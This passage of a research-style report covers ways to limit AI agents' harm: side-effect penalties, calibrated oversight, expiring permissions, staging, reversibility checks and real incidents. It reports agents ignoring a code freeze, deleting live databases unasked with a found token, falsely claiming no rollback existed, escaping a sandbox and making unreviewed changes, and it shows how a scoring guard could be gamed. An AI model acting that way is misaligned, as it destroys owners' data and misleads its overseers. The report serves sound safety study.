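| Build grey cells while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty raised the reward because it happened to guide the agents, which were still learning. An agent that had learned its task perfectly would gain nothing from a penalty.

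They also tried a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. It protected the green cells better than AUP in two of the tasks, but the agent earned less reward. When new yellow cells kept appearing, the agent usually earned no reward with this penalty, because the grid changed no matter what the agent did.

In the small grids, adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects, but in SafeLife four or eight goals worked worse than one, which was hard to explain. Raising the final penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving. The main results come from the grids on which the agents had trained. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training grids, although agents with AUP still caused fewer than agents without a penalty.

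A robot's designer can calculate the highest force of a blunt collision before switching the robot on. In SafeLife, the researchers had to run the agent to learn how many green cells it would disturb, and the damage ranged from 28 to 75 per cent of the usual level across four similar tasks. They warn developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

### Setting a target for the rate of harm

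Overman and Bayati's method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, lets the designer choose a rate of harm in advance. The penalty on each action the agent proposes depends on how differently a panel of overseers, usually weaker language models, scores that action and a cautious default. After each action, the system changes the penalty's weight λ by η × (loss − α), where α is the average loss the designer will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment.

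Adding up the adjustments explains why this controls the average. Over T actions, λ changes by η times the difference between the total loss and αT. Rearranging gives

average loss = α + (final λ − starting λ) / (ηT).

The average can therefore stay well above the target only if λ keeps rising. But at some value, which we can call λ_safe, the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain by departing from the default. The agent then takes the default every time, the losses stop and λ falls again. It can never exceed λ_safe by more than η, so

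average loss ≤ α + [(λ_safe − starting λ)/η + 1] / T.

If λ starts at 0, λ_safe is 3 and η is 0.3, the expression in square brackets is 11. With a target of 5 per cent, the guarantee is 8.7 per cent over 300 actions and 5.1 per cent over 10,000.

The proof needs a prompt and accurate report of each loss, as well as a harmless default and overseers that can tell it from every other action. Overman and Bayati also show what happens when reports are late or wrong. If losses are reported up to 50 actions late, the expression in brackets grows by 50, which matters less as T increases. Random errors in the reported losses tend to cancel out, but if a lenient judge always understates the loss by 0.03, the true average may stay 3 percentage points above the target forever.

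### Coding tasks and adventure games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests for open-source software. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, or proposed code changes, with different amounts of effort. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of containing a deliberate security fault. The other two were honest attempts, and the quickest served as the cautious default. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing only four randomly chosen files from the project. The loss was 1 if the system accepted a faulty patch and 0 otherwise.

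| Setting | Faulty patches accepted | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The solution rates are low partly because the agent had at most twelve turns per patch. The system still stayed close to most of its targets, and the designer could move it along the scale by changing one number.

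At the 5 per cent target, the system solved only seven more tasks out of 300 than the cautious default, but it accepted fifteen faulty patches. A task counts as solved when the patch passes the project's tests, so some of the solved tasks may have faulty patches.

A system that took the most thorough patch in one task out of eleven, chosen at random, and the cautious default in the rest would accept 5.0 per cent faulty patches and solve about 13.5 per cent of the tasks. The overseers' scores raised the share of tasks solved by less than one percentage point. Most of the control in this experiment seems to have come from adjusting λ, and little from the overseers' ability to tell good patches from bad.

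Unlike the lottery, the adjustment rule works even if the designer does not know how often patches are faulty. In a further test, the chance of a fault rose from 20 to 80 per cent for the middle hundred tasks and then fell back. With a target of 5 per cent, the system accepted 6.7 per cent faulty patches before the rise, 6.1 per cent during it and 3.8 per cent afterwards. A majority vote among the overseers, with a threshold that also adapted to past results, let through 18.2 per cent in the middle period. The method also stayed close to its targets with models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family. At the 5 per cent target, it accepted 7.1 per cent faulty patches with one overseer and 4.7 per cent with ten.

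The second set of tests used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played two of the games, and five copies of Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was the option with the fewest ethical violations. Only avoidable violations counted as losses, meaning those beyond the number in the default. Each figure is an average of ten runs of 100 steps:

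| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

A target of 15 per cent did not reduce the player's reward in the first game, but reduced it by about a fifth in the second. The player narrowly missed the 5 per cent target in both games, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short runs.

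The games were an easy case in one respect, because Sonnet 4.5 supplied a count of violations for every option, which the system needed to choose the default and calculate the loss. With such a count, a designer could simply forbid avoidable violations and let the agent choose the most rewarding of the remaining options. Overman and Bayati did not test that rule.

### How a target differs from a ceiling

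They also compare the method with AUP at a fixed λ. An agent crosses a grid with eight species of animal, which are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and does harm by entering a square where animals live. In a summer run of 70 steps, the harm score was 88 with the fixed penalty and 61 with the adjusted one. In winter, the scores were 19 and 55, respectively.

Overman and Bayati consider the extra harm in winter a reasonable tradeoff, because the agent with the adjusted penalty also visited 36 squares instead of 19. But under the adjustment rule, every harmless step lowers λ, so an agent in safer surroundings takes more risks until its losses approach the target again. A speed limit, by contrast, does not rise when the factory floor is empty of people. The loss also counted stepping onto a square with one animal the same as stepping onto a square with ten.

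The rule is least suitable for rare disasters. Multiplying the bound by T gives the number of bad outcomes it allows. In the example with λ_safe at 3, that number is αT + 11, so even a target of zero allows eleven disasters, unless the designer starts λ so high that the agent almost always takes the default. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with monitoring of individual actions.

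### Penalties on named harms

Other recent experiments with language-model agents penalize particular harms that the designers listed beforehand. They do not test the central hope behind AUP, that auxiliary goals chosen without a particular harm in mind will still protect against it. No published experiment appears to have tried random auxiliary goals on a language-model agent.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied pairs of agents sharing a codebase. Each agent was allowed to edit only its own files and was supposed to ask a reviewer for any other change. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents often made unreviewed changes to their own files as favours to each other. In some tasks, the obvious change would break an absent third team's software, although a harmless alternative existed.

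The researchers told agents based on GPT-6 Luna that they would earn ten points for each test they passed and lose ten for each of an absent team's tests that failed. The agents also saw a record of the points they had lost. Without the penalty, agents did favours in 77.5 per cent of tasks, and 43.9 per cent of these favours harmed another team. With the penalty, they did favours in 70.5 per cent of tasks, and 24.1 per cent of these were harmful. The share of all tasks with a harmful favour therefore fell by half, from 34 to 17 per cent.

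In one task, an agent without the penalty raised a limit shared by every service from 100 to 1,000. With the penalty, it created a separate limit for the one service that needed the change. But in another task, the penalty discouraged an agent from doing a harmless favour, and the share of agents that completed the task they needed help with fell from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

Telling agents what damage they had caused worked about as well as deducting points for it. When agents lost no points but received a report of which change had broken another team's software, harmful favours fell to 18 per cent of tasks, and the share of requesters that succeeded rose to 83.5 per cent. An agent that reads about a penalty in its instructions may also treat it mainly as information, since losing points does not change the model itself.

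In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) built the penalty into training instead. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a real computer system. A program checked each command against a list of rules and subtracted points for destructive commands, such as deleting a database. The model broke the rules an average of 3.71 times per task when trained on task success alone, and 0.66 times when trained with the penalty. With the penalty it also issued about thirteen useful commands per task instead of four, so the drop in violations did not come from doing less.

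This model was too weak to show how much the penalty reduces useful work. It completed 12 per cent of tasks without the penalty and 10 per cent with it, a difference within the variation between training runs. In a separate test, Li and Shi removed the reward for finishing tasks and kept only the penalty. Every model they trained this way stopped completing tasks, much as the SafeLife agent stopped moving when λ was too high.

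Even the successful training left about two violations in every three tasks. The program that imposed the penalty needed only the command and the state of the system before the command ran. A designer could therefore use the same program to block any command that would violate the listed rules. If the agent could not get around the program, this would eliminate those violations without any training.

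## Controlled tests of limits set from outside

Engineers use programs outside the model to enforce limits on language-model agents. In 2026, several research groups tested some of these limits under controlled conditions.

### What each limit caps

Permissions and sandboxes limit an agent's reach. A permission system lists the files, accounts and commands an agent may use, and blocks any tool call outside that list. A sandbox often has little or no internet access and holds only a copy of the files, so a command that deletes everything it can find deletes only the copy. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs. Agents such as OpenAI's Codex give each task its own sandbox in the cloud, so one task cannot damage another's files. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, has several permission modes, ranging from asking the user about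 every tool call to asking about none.

Rate limits and step limits cap an agent's speed. A program counts the agent's actions and blocks any more once they reach the limit for that minute or hour. Agents can also get stuck in a loop, or create sub-agents that create more sub-agents. Zhou and colleagues explain that, to prevent this, the program that runs the agent usually sets a maximum number of steps, a maximum depth of sub-agents and a time limit for the run.

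These limits do not stop an agent from doing harm with a single action. Rajah & Tann Asia, a law firm, says a malfunctioning agent can disrupt other systems by flooding them with requests or by deleting the code that a company's products run on. A rate limit prevents the flooding but not the deletion, which may take only one command.

A budget caps the money or computing time an agent can use. The program keeps a running total and stops the agent when the total reaches the cap. This works like a robot's energy tank, with dollars or seconds in place of joules.

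Engineers have three main ways to keep an agent's actions reversible. With staging, the agent changes a copy, and a program transfers the changes to the real system only after a check. Approval makes the agent wait until a person agrees to an action. Rollback restores an earlier saved version after something goes wrong.

A person who receives too many approval requests may click "yes" without reading them, a problem that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* calls approval fatigue. The paper's remedy is for the program to block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones automatically, and send only the rest to a person.

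An action has to pass every limit that applies to it, so the strictest limit sets the maximum. Suppose an agent may send ten emails an hour, must stop after three hours, and has a budget of fifty cents, with each email costing two cents. The rate and time limits together would allow 30 emails, but the budget allows only 25, so the agent can send at most 25, whatever instructions it receives. However, one email with the company's customer list attached could do more harm than the other 24 together.

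### Official guidance

Governments have begun to ask companies to set limits before an agent starts work. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that an agent's risk depends on what it can do, whether its actions are reversible, and how much it decides for itself. It recommends that organisations restrict the agent's tools and its access to other systems at the planning stage, and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

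IMDA published the framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework acknowledges that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale. The revised version suggests recording how often and how quickly human reviewers overrule an agent, because a reviewer who approves everything within seconds is probably not checking. IMDA leaves each organisation to design its own boundaries, whereas ISO publishes a tolerable force for each region of the body.

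In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance on securing AI agents with five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the agencies recommend starting agents on lower-risk tasks and extending their use step by step. Held and colleagues followed the same principle when they raised a robot's torque limit as its policy broke fewer rules, but they could use a measured violation rate to decide how far to raise it.

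### Permissions that expire

An agent often needs a file for only part of its task. If it keeps access for the whole task, it can later misuse the file by mistake or by following a malicious instruction. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested PORTICO, a program that withdraws each extra permission when the agent no longer needs it.

In one example, a coding agent has to add a time limit to one file and carry the change over to a second. At first it can use only the first file and its test. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO checks the request against rules that people wrote before the task began, and issues a key for that file that stops working once the tests pass. PORTICO runs the tests itself and does not rely on the agent's claims about whether the work is done, so the agent cannot extend its own access.

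Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system whose temporary keys never expired. Agents completed the task in all ten runs with each system. When they then tried to read the file again, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other system allowed them all. In six further cases, a malicious instruction told the agent to use an old key to change a file, alter the project's version history or send data over the network. PORTICO blocked all six, and the system without expiry allowed them. These trials confirm that the mechanism works, but they do not measure how often agents misuse old permissions.

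Broader tests used the coding model Qwen3-Coder 30B. In one set of tasks, the agent could reach tempting but forbidden files and commands. Another set required access beyond the agent's initial permissions.

| Limit on the agent | Runs with a forbidden action | Runs completed when extra access was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% |
| Fixed list of tools and paths | 82% | 97% |
| Sandbox | 86% | 97% |
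| Permissions that expire | 0% | 87% |
| Initial permissions only | 0% | 21% |

The sandbox and the fixed list did not reduce the amount of work the agent finished, but they prevented few forbidden actions, because most of the forbidden files were inside the area where the agent was free to work. The strictest limit prevented every forbidden action, but it also prevented almost four fifths of the useful work. Using permissions that expire recovered most of that work. The counts of zero violations are less impressive than they look, because PORTICO enforced the same written rules that the researchers used to count violations. If the rules had wrongly permitted access to a file, PORTICO would have permitted it too, and the count would still have been zero.

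The effect of the limits on task completion also varied with the task and the model. On 14 tasks from real software projects, Qwen3-Coder finished every task under every limit. In 42 further combinations of task and model, agents with expiring permissions finished 31, while agents that kept their permissions finished all 42. Some rules withdrew access too early, and some agents failed to ask for it again.

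Withdrawing an agent's permission to read a file does not remove what the agent has already read. If the file contained a password, the password may still be in the text that the model works from. The agent can then disclose it through any channel that remains open.

### Agents that leave the sandbox

Unlike a robot's program under a torque limit, an agent in a sandbox may look for a way around its limit. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside the sandbox. The company rated the incident low severity.

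A torque limit gives the same protection whichever policy controls the arm, whereas the protection from a flawed sandbox depends partly on whether the model inside finds and exploits the flaw.

### Predicting the damage from a repair

An agent can do harm even when it stays within its permissions. For example, an agent that repairs servers needs permission to restart them, and restarting one service can cut off others that depend on it. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, a system that estimates this damage before a repair goes ahead.

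The experiment used a social-network application on test servers, with 100 trials for each of five kinds of deliberately caused fault: an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, a wrong setting and an erratic network connection. A language model of roughly GPT-4's ability, far behind the best current models, proposed repairs. With GuardedAct, the model could choose only from five kinds of action, such as restarting a service or restoring its previous settings.

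GuardedAct tries each proposed repair on a replica of the application that replays the last five minutes of traffic. It then calculates a blast radius:

B = the sum, over nearby services, of traffic weight × share of the time the service runs badly.

A service counts as running badly if its slowest responses take over 50 per cent longer than before, or if its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. Suppose a restart would make a busy service with a weight of 0.8 run badly for half of the simulated minute, and a quiet one with a weight of 0.2 run badly for all of it. B is then 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

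The system combines B with a score r for how easily someone can undo that kind of repair. Restoring old settings has an r of 0.9, and restarting a service has an r of 0.1. The result is a confidence score:

confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r),

where B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs that the model has proposed for the same fault. GuardedAct carries out repairs that score at least 0.6 and refers the others to a person.

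| Method | Trials that recovered | Healthy services harmed | Successful rollbacks | Actions referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 55% | 0% |
| Fixed repair for each fault | 66.0% | 19.8% | 62% | 0% |
| Model limited to five kinds of action | 78.0% | 14.2% | 70% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 90% | 35% |

The unguarded model did most harm after memory leaks, when it damaged 35 per cent of previously healthy services. It restarted the leaking service, and the disruption spread to three others. Across all faults, more than half of the reduction in harm came from the short list of permitted actions, without any prediction of damage. GuardedAct's further gain depended partly on people, who had to handle a third of the proposed actions. The simulation added only about eight seconds per action.

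Raising the required score from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the rate of harm from 12 per cent to below 2 per cent. But the share of trials that recovered fell from 94 to 65 per cent, and the share of actions referred to a person rose from 5 to 80 per cent. In a separate test, Cai and colleagues removed the score requirement, and recoveries fell by 14 to 20 percentage points. They attribute this to risky repairs that caused new failures. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the first test, in which the lowest required score produced the most recoveries.

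Unlike a measurement in joules, a repair's score under the formula depends on the other repairs listed, so a model could get a harmful repair through by listing a worse one beside it. For example, a restart with a B of 0.6 scores only 0.1 if it is the most damaging repair on the list, so it goes to a person. If the model adds another repair with a B of 1.5, the same restart scores 0.64 and goes ahead.

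The prediction can be no more accurate than the replica. GuardedAct relies on having a complete map of which services depend on which, and it can approve a repair that looks harmless but is applied to the wrong service.

### Holding actions until the task is complete

The system in *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for prediction by delaying the effects of an agent's actions. It writes the agent's file changes to a shadow copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. When the agent has finished the task, Cordon checks all the changes and messages together, then either puts them all into effect or discards them all.

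Checking an agent's steps together can reveal harm that no single step shows. Suppose an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and posts the summary to a staff chat. Each step is routine. Cordon records which earlier results each action drew on, so it can trace the message back to the secret even if the agent has reworded it.

Chen and colleagues wrote 45 risky workflows by pairing each of nine types of existing defence with each of five types of risk. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. The existing defences stopped it in 14, detected it too late in 5 and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped all 45 actions before they took effect. The researchers tested each existing defence alone, so a company that combined several might stop more than 14. The researchers also designed both the workflows and the rules that Cordon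 applied to them.

In one workflow, a cleanup command would have deleted many files in a folder where the agent had permission to work. A sandbox would have allowed this, and a rate limit would have counted it as one command. Cordon ran the command on the shadow copy, counted the deletions and cancelled them because they exceeded a set limit. This comes close to measuring the size of an action before it does any damage. But the number of files is a poor measure of their value, so Cordon would allow a command that deleted a few important files, such as last year's accounts.

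Cordon also restored files more reliably than Git, the usual program for tracking versions of code. In five scripted failures, each repeated three times, Cordon removed every unwanted change, and the task could resume in all 15 trials. Two standard Git commands left a median of 73 differences because they ignored files that Git was not tracking, and the task could not resume in any trial with either command. With an added command that deletes untracked files, the task could resume in 12 of 15 trials. The other three failed because Git did not reverse a change to file permissions.

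Agents with Cordon did about as well as agents without it on two standard sets of harmless tasks. In the risky workflows, Cordon raised the average time per task from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the approver accepted every request. A busy employee would probably take longer to answer, and anyone who accepted every request would release the harmful actions Cordon had held back.

### Actions that nobody can take back

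Cordon cannot recall a message after releasing it from the outbox. It can keep a record of what the agent sent and why, and somebody can send a correction. But if the message disclosed a customer's medical history, the recipient still knows it, even if the sender restores every file on their computer.

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) classify tools by their consequences. Moving a calendar event is a change the agent can correct. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though the only change in the mailbox is one more message. They told a small language model to get the user's confirmation before any destructive action, but this instruction was not a hard cap, and in one set of tests the model deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times.

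A program outside the model could enforce the rule if it had a way to identify destructive tools. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive. But under the standard these labels are only hints, so a limit that relies on them depends on the provider labeling tools accurately.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether an agent could undo a tool call. A person first writes down, for each tool, which other tool reverses it, under what conditions and at what loss. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of calls that would restore the earlier state. It scores each step from 0 to 1. A perfect reversal scores 1, a cancellation that incurs a fee scores less, and an effect outside the system scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its worst step,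 and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.8 or if it finds no sequence.

The researchers tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They compared it with a critic, a second language model that judged each proposed change. They ran each combination of model, business and method 150 times and scored it by the average reward for handling the customer's request correctly.

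For the airline, all six models scored higher with POLAR than with the critic. In the other two businesses, scores were lower with POLAR than with the critic in ten of twelve comparisons. Compared with no protection, POLAR raised the score in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and business. One of the stronger models, gpt-oss-120B, scored 0.455 in the shop without protection, 0.401 with the critic and 0.213 with POLAR. Many customers contact a shop about returns and exchanges, but POLAR blocked the model's attempts to process returns 150 times and exchanges 103 times because both have effects outside the shop's database.

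A further test casts doubt on the gains for the airline. Kang and colleagues removed most of the entries about how to reverse an action, so that POLAR blocked nearly every change the agent proposed. With one of the smaller models, this raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may do better simply because it changes less. The reward does not measure whether a blocked call would have harmed anyone, so the experiment cannot show how much harm POLAR prevented.

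A customer may want an irreversible action, such as a refund, and an action that is easy to reverse can do harm in the meantime, for example if an agent switches off a hospital's appointment system for an hour. Irreversibility is therefore a better reason to ask a person than to refuse.

### How the limits compare with a robot's

The limits on software agents have some of the five properties that make the robot limit work.

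| Limit | Measurable | Bounds the worst harm | Adds up | Enforced from outside | Threshold from measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and permissions | Yes, as a list | Only for things out of reach | No | Yes, if there are no gaps | No |
| Rate and step limits | Yes | No | With a shared counter | Yes | No |
| Budgets | Yes | Only for the resource itself | With a shared account | Yes | No |
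| Staging and rollback | Partly | Only for what the system can restore | Within one task | Yes, for actions that pass through it | No |

An inspector can read a list of permissions or count commands without knowing what the agent is trying to do. Reversibility is harder to measure. Cordon has to follow information from one step to the next, and POLAR needs somebody to describe every tool correctly. If a tool changes something that Cordon doesn't track, Cordon can neither check the change nor roll it back.

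Permissions limit harm by restricting what an agent can reach. An agent cannot delete a database it has no access to, whatever it intends. In the worst case, everything within its reach is lost or disclosed. Staging gives a stronger guarantee, because the agent changes only a shadow copy and the original stays undamaged until those changes take effect.

Counts of actions and amounts of money can be summed, so one shared counter can cap the total for any number of copies of an agent. Wang's shared risk allowance applies the same idea to the probability of a catastrophe. An agent's reach, meaning what it can access and whom it can contact, can't be summed this way. An agent that can read customer records but can't contact anyone outside the company can't leak them, and neither can an agent that can send emails but can't see the records. If the two can exchange messages, they can leak every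 record, and an inspector who examined each agent separately would miss this.

All of these limits can run outside the agent, which is an advantage over a penalty in its reward. But they are independent of the agent, as a robot's safety controller is of the robot, only as long as the agent cannot change the limiting program, find a gap in it or persuade a person to lift the limit.

None of the thresholds has a basis comparable to the experiments on pain. Kang and colleagues chose the required score of 0.8 themselves, and somebody has to write PORTICO's rules for each task. GuardedAct comes closest, because Cai and colleagues measured how much harm occurred at different settings. An operator who would accept harm in 4 per cent of cases could set the required score at about 0.55. At that setting, the system recovered about 90 per cent of the time and referred 28 per cent of actions to a person.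 Those figures come from one application with five kinds of fault, so a company with different software would have to repeat the measurements.

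## Records of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on the company's Claude models. About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

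The 80 per cent figure counts any safeguard, so it includes an agent that has to ask before it sends an email but is allowed to delete any file it can find. The remaining fifth of the sample, about 200,000 calls, came from agents with no visible safeguard, although some of their owners may have had protections that did not appear in the data.

### One call at a time

Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, so they had Claude classify them. For each call, Claude received the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point, estimated whether a person was involved, and scored the risk from 1 (a mistake would have no consequences) to 10 (a mistake could do substantial harm). The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and installing bug fixes on live websites averaged 3.6. The highest average,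 6.0, was for calls involving hidden code for stealing access keys. Anthropic suspects that many of these calls were security tests, but the method cannot distinguish tests from real use.

When the researchers checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes detected a person where there was none. The 73 per cent figure is therefore an upper limit. Human involvement fell with task complexity, from 87 per cent of calls in the simplest tasks to 67 per cent in the most complex.

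The method misses harm that builds up over many calls, because Anthropic has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one session. Suppose a shop's pricing agent starts a new conversation every hour and lowers a price by 1 per cent each time. The classifier would classify each change as small and easy to reverse. After a hundred hours, though, the price would be 63 per cent lower, and the shop may have sold its whole stock at a loss.

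At the average rate of 0.8 per cent, about eight of every 1,000 calls an agent makes would be irreversible. If every call carried the same independent chance, the agent would have a 55 per cent chance of taking at least one irreversible action in its first hundred calls. These figures are only illustrative, since real agents differ widely. One that answers customers' emails may do something irreversible in every conversation, while one that edits code on a test machine may never do so. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the sample, which probably lowers the average, because programmers can usually undo an edit.

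An irreversible action also isn't necessarily harmful, and many of the eight would be emails that somebody wanted to send. But the frequency of irreversible actions is a poor substitute for the limit on a robot, because the pain threshold applies to the hardest contact, however many gentle ones precede it, and a single irreversible call can cost a company more than the other 999 combined.

People who are asked to approve an agent's actions may not pay much attention. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93 per cent of requests for permission and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness.

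New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of the agent's turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Interrupting can work well when a turn lasts 45 minutes, as the very longest did by January 2026, but it doesn't help against a command that finishes in seconds.

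The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, and its figures may already be out of date. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the share of projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to a later Anthropic report on Claude Code.

### A shared database at Replit

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of an app that SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was vibe coding (building by describing it to an AI system). SaaStr describes the incident in *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*. After nine days of work, SaaStr declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. When some of its database queries came back empty, it ran commands that destroyed 1,206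 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The missing cap was on what the agent could reach. SaaStr had assumed that the trial version of its app had its own database, but it shared one with the live version. A slower agent or one with a smaller budget would have been no safer, because the destructive commands were few and used little of the budget.

Replit had kept earlier versions of the data, so the harm was reversible, but SaaStr nearly failed to find this out. The agent, which had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks, wrote that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback was impossible. SaaStr eventually recovered the data. A backup is useful only if the owner knows it exists, and an agent that has just damaged the data is a poor source of that information.

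Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July by promising to separate development databases from live ones automatically, TechTarget reported. According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read it only through a copy. This puts a hard limit on what the agent can do, whereas SaaStr had only an instruction to restrain it. Replit can also recover a live database for seven days after a user removes it by mistake.

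The agent can still affect the live data indirectly. It can change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and Replit makes the same change to the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit first warns the user about changes that could remove data and waits for approval. If the agent renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it was a rename, the live data in that column is lost. The protection therefore depends on the user reading the warning, which is a general weakness of requiring approval.

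Replit also introduced a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it would enforce a code freeze, because a user who switches back to the ordinary mode must once again rely on instructions alone to stop the agent from making changes.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The nine-second deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account within two days, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, when it found that a set of login details did not match. Without being asked, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting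 company Railway.

To do that, the agent needed a token, a long password that lets one program use another. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also let its holder delete volumes. The agent sent one command, which deleted the volume along with the live database and backups stored on it.

Crane's customers discovered the damage on Saturday morning, when the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it and helped its customers reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports an outage of 30 hours, 12,000 times as long as the deletion took.

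Reach was again the main quantity without a cap, and this time there was no limit on irreversible actions either. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but a deletion command sent directly to its programming interface took effect immediately.

Written rules failed to protect PocketOS, as they had failed to protect SaaStr. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands on the code's version history unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of how the model chose the command. Crane concludes that instructions are only advice and that the token system and the programming interface should enforce the rules.

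Enforcement outside the model can also fail. Crane cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. A Cursor team member attributed this to a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, a setting meant to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves.

Crane wrote before the outcome was known. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and reports that the company recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as a fire, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. The harm was reversible, but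 only by Railway, which for more than a day could not tell Crane whether it would succeed.

Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited power, but Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens restricted to a single workspace or project. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS's token had the widest scope because the website did not make the choice clear. Both agree that the token could do far more than its purpose required. A project token would have kept the agent out of other projects. Crane wanted a token that would permit changes to web addresses but forbid deletions, and Abdelwahab does not describe one.

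Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, however the command is sent, and also delays the deletion of backups. The delay gives the owner time to cancel, and Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes. Slowing the agent would not have reduced the loss. The delay does not stop an agent from overwriting records or sending them to a stranger.

### Faster attacks on familiar weaknesses

Speed matters more when an agent has to try many things before one works, as an attacker's agent does. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in attacks with AI agents since September 2026. According to the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The changes, as Alexander Martin summarises them in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven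 attacks* (2026), are that agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from their failures immediately and cost little to run. They also don't tire, so an attack can go on for longer.

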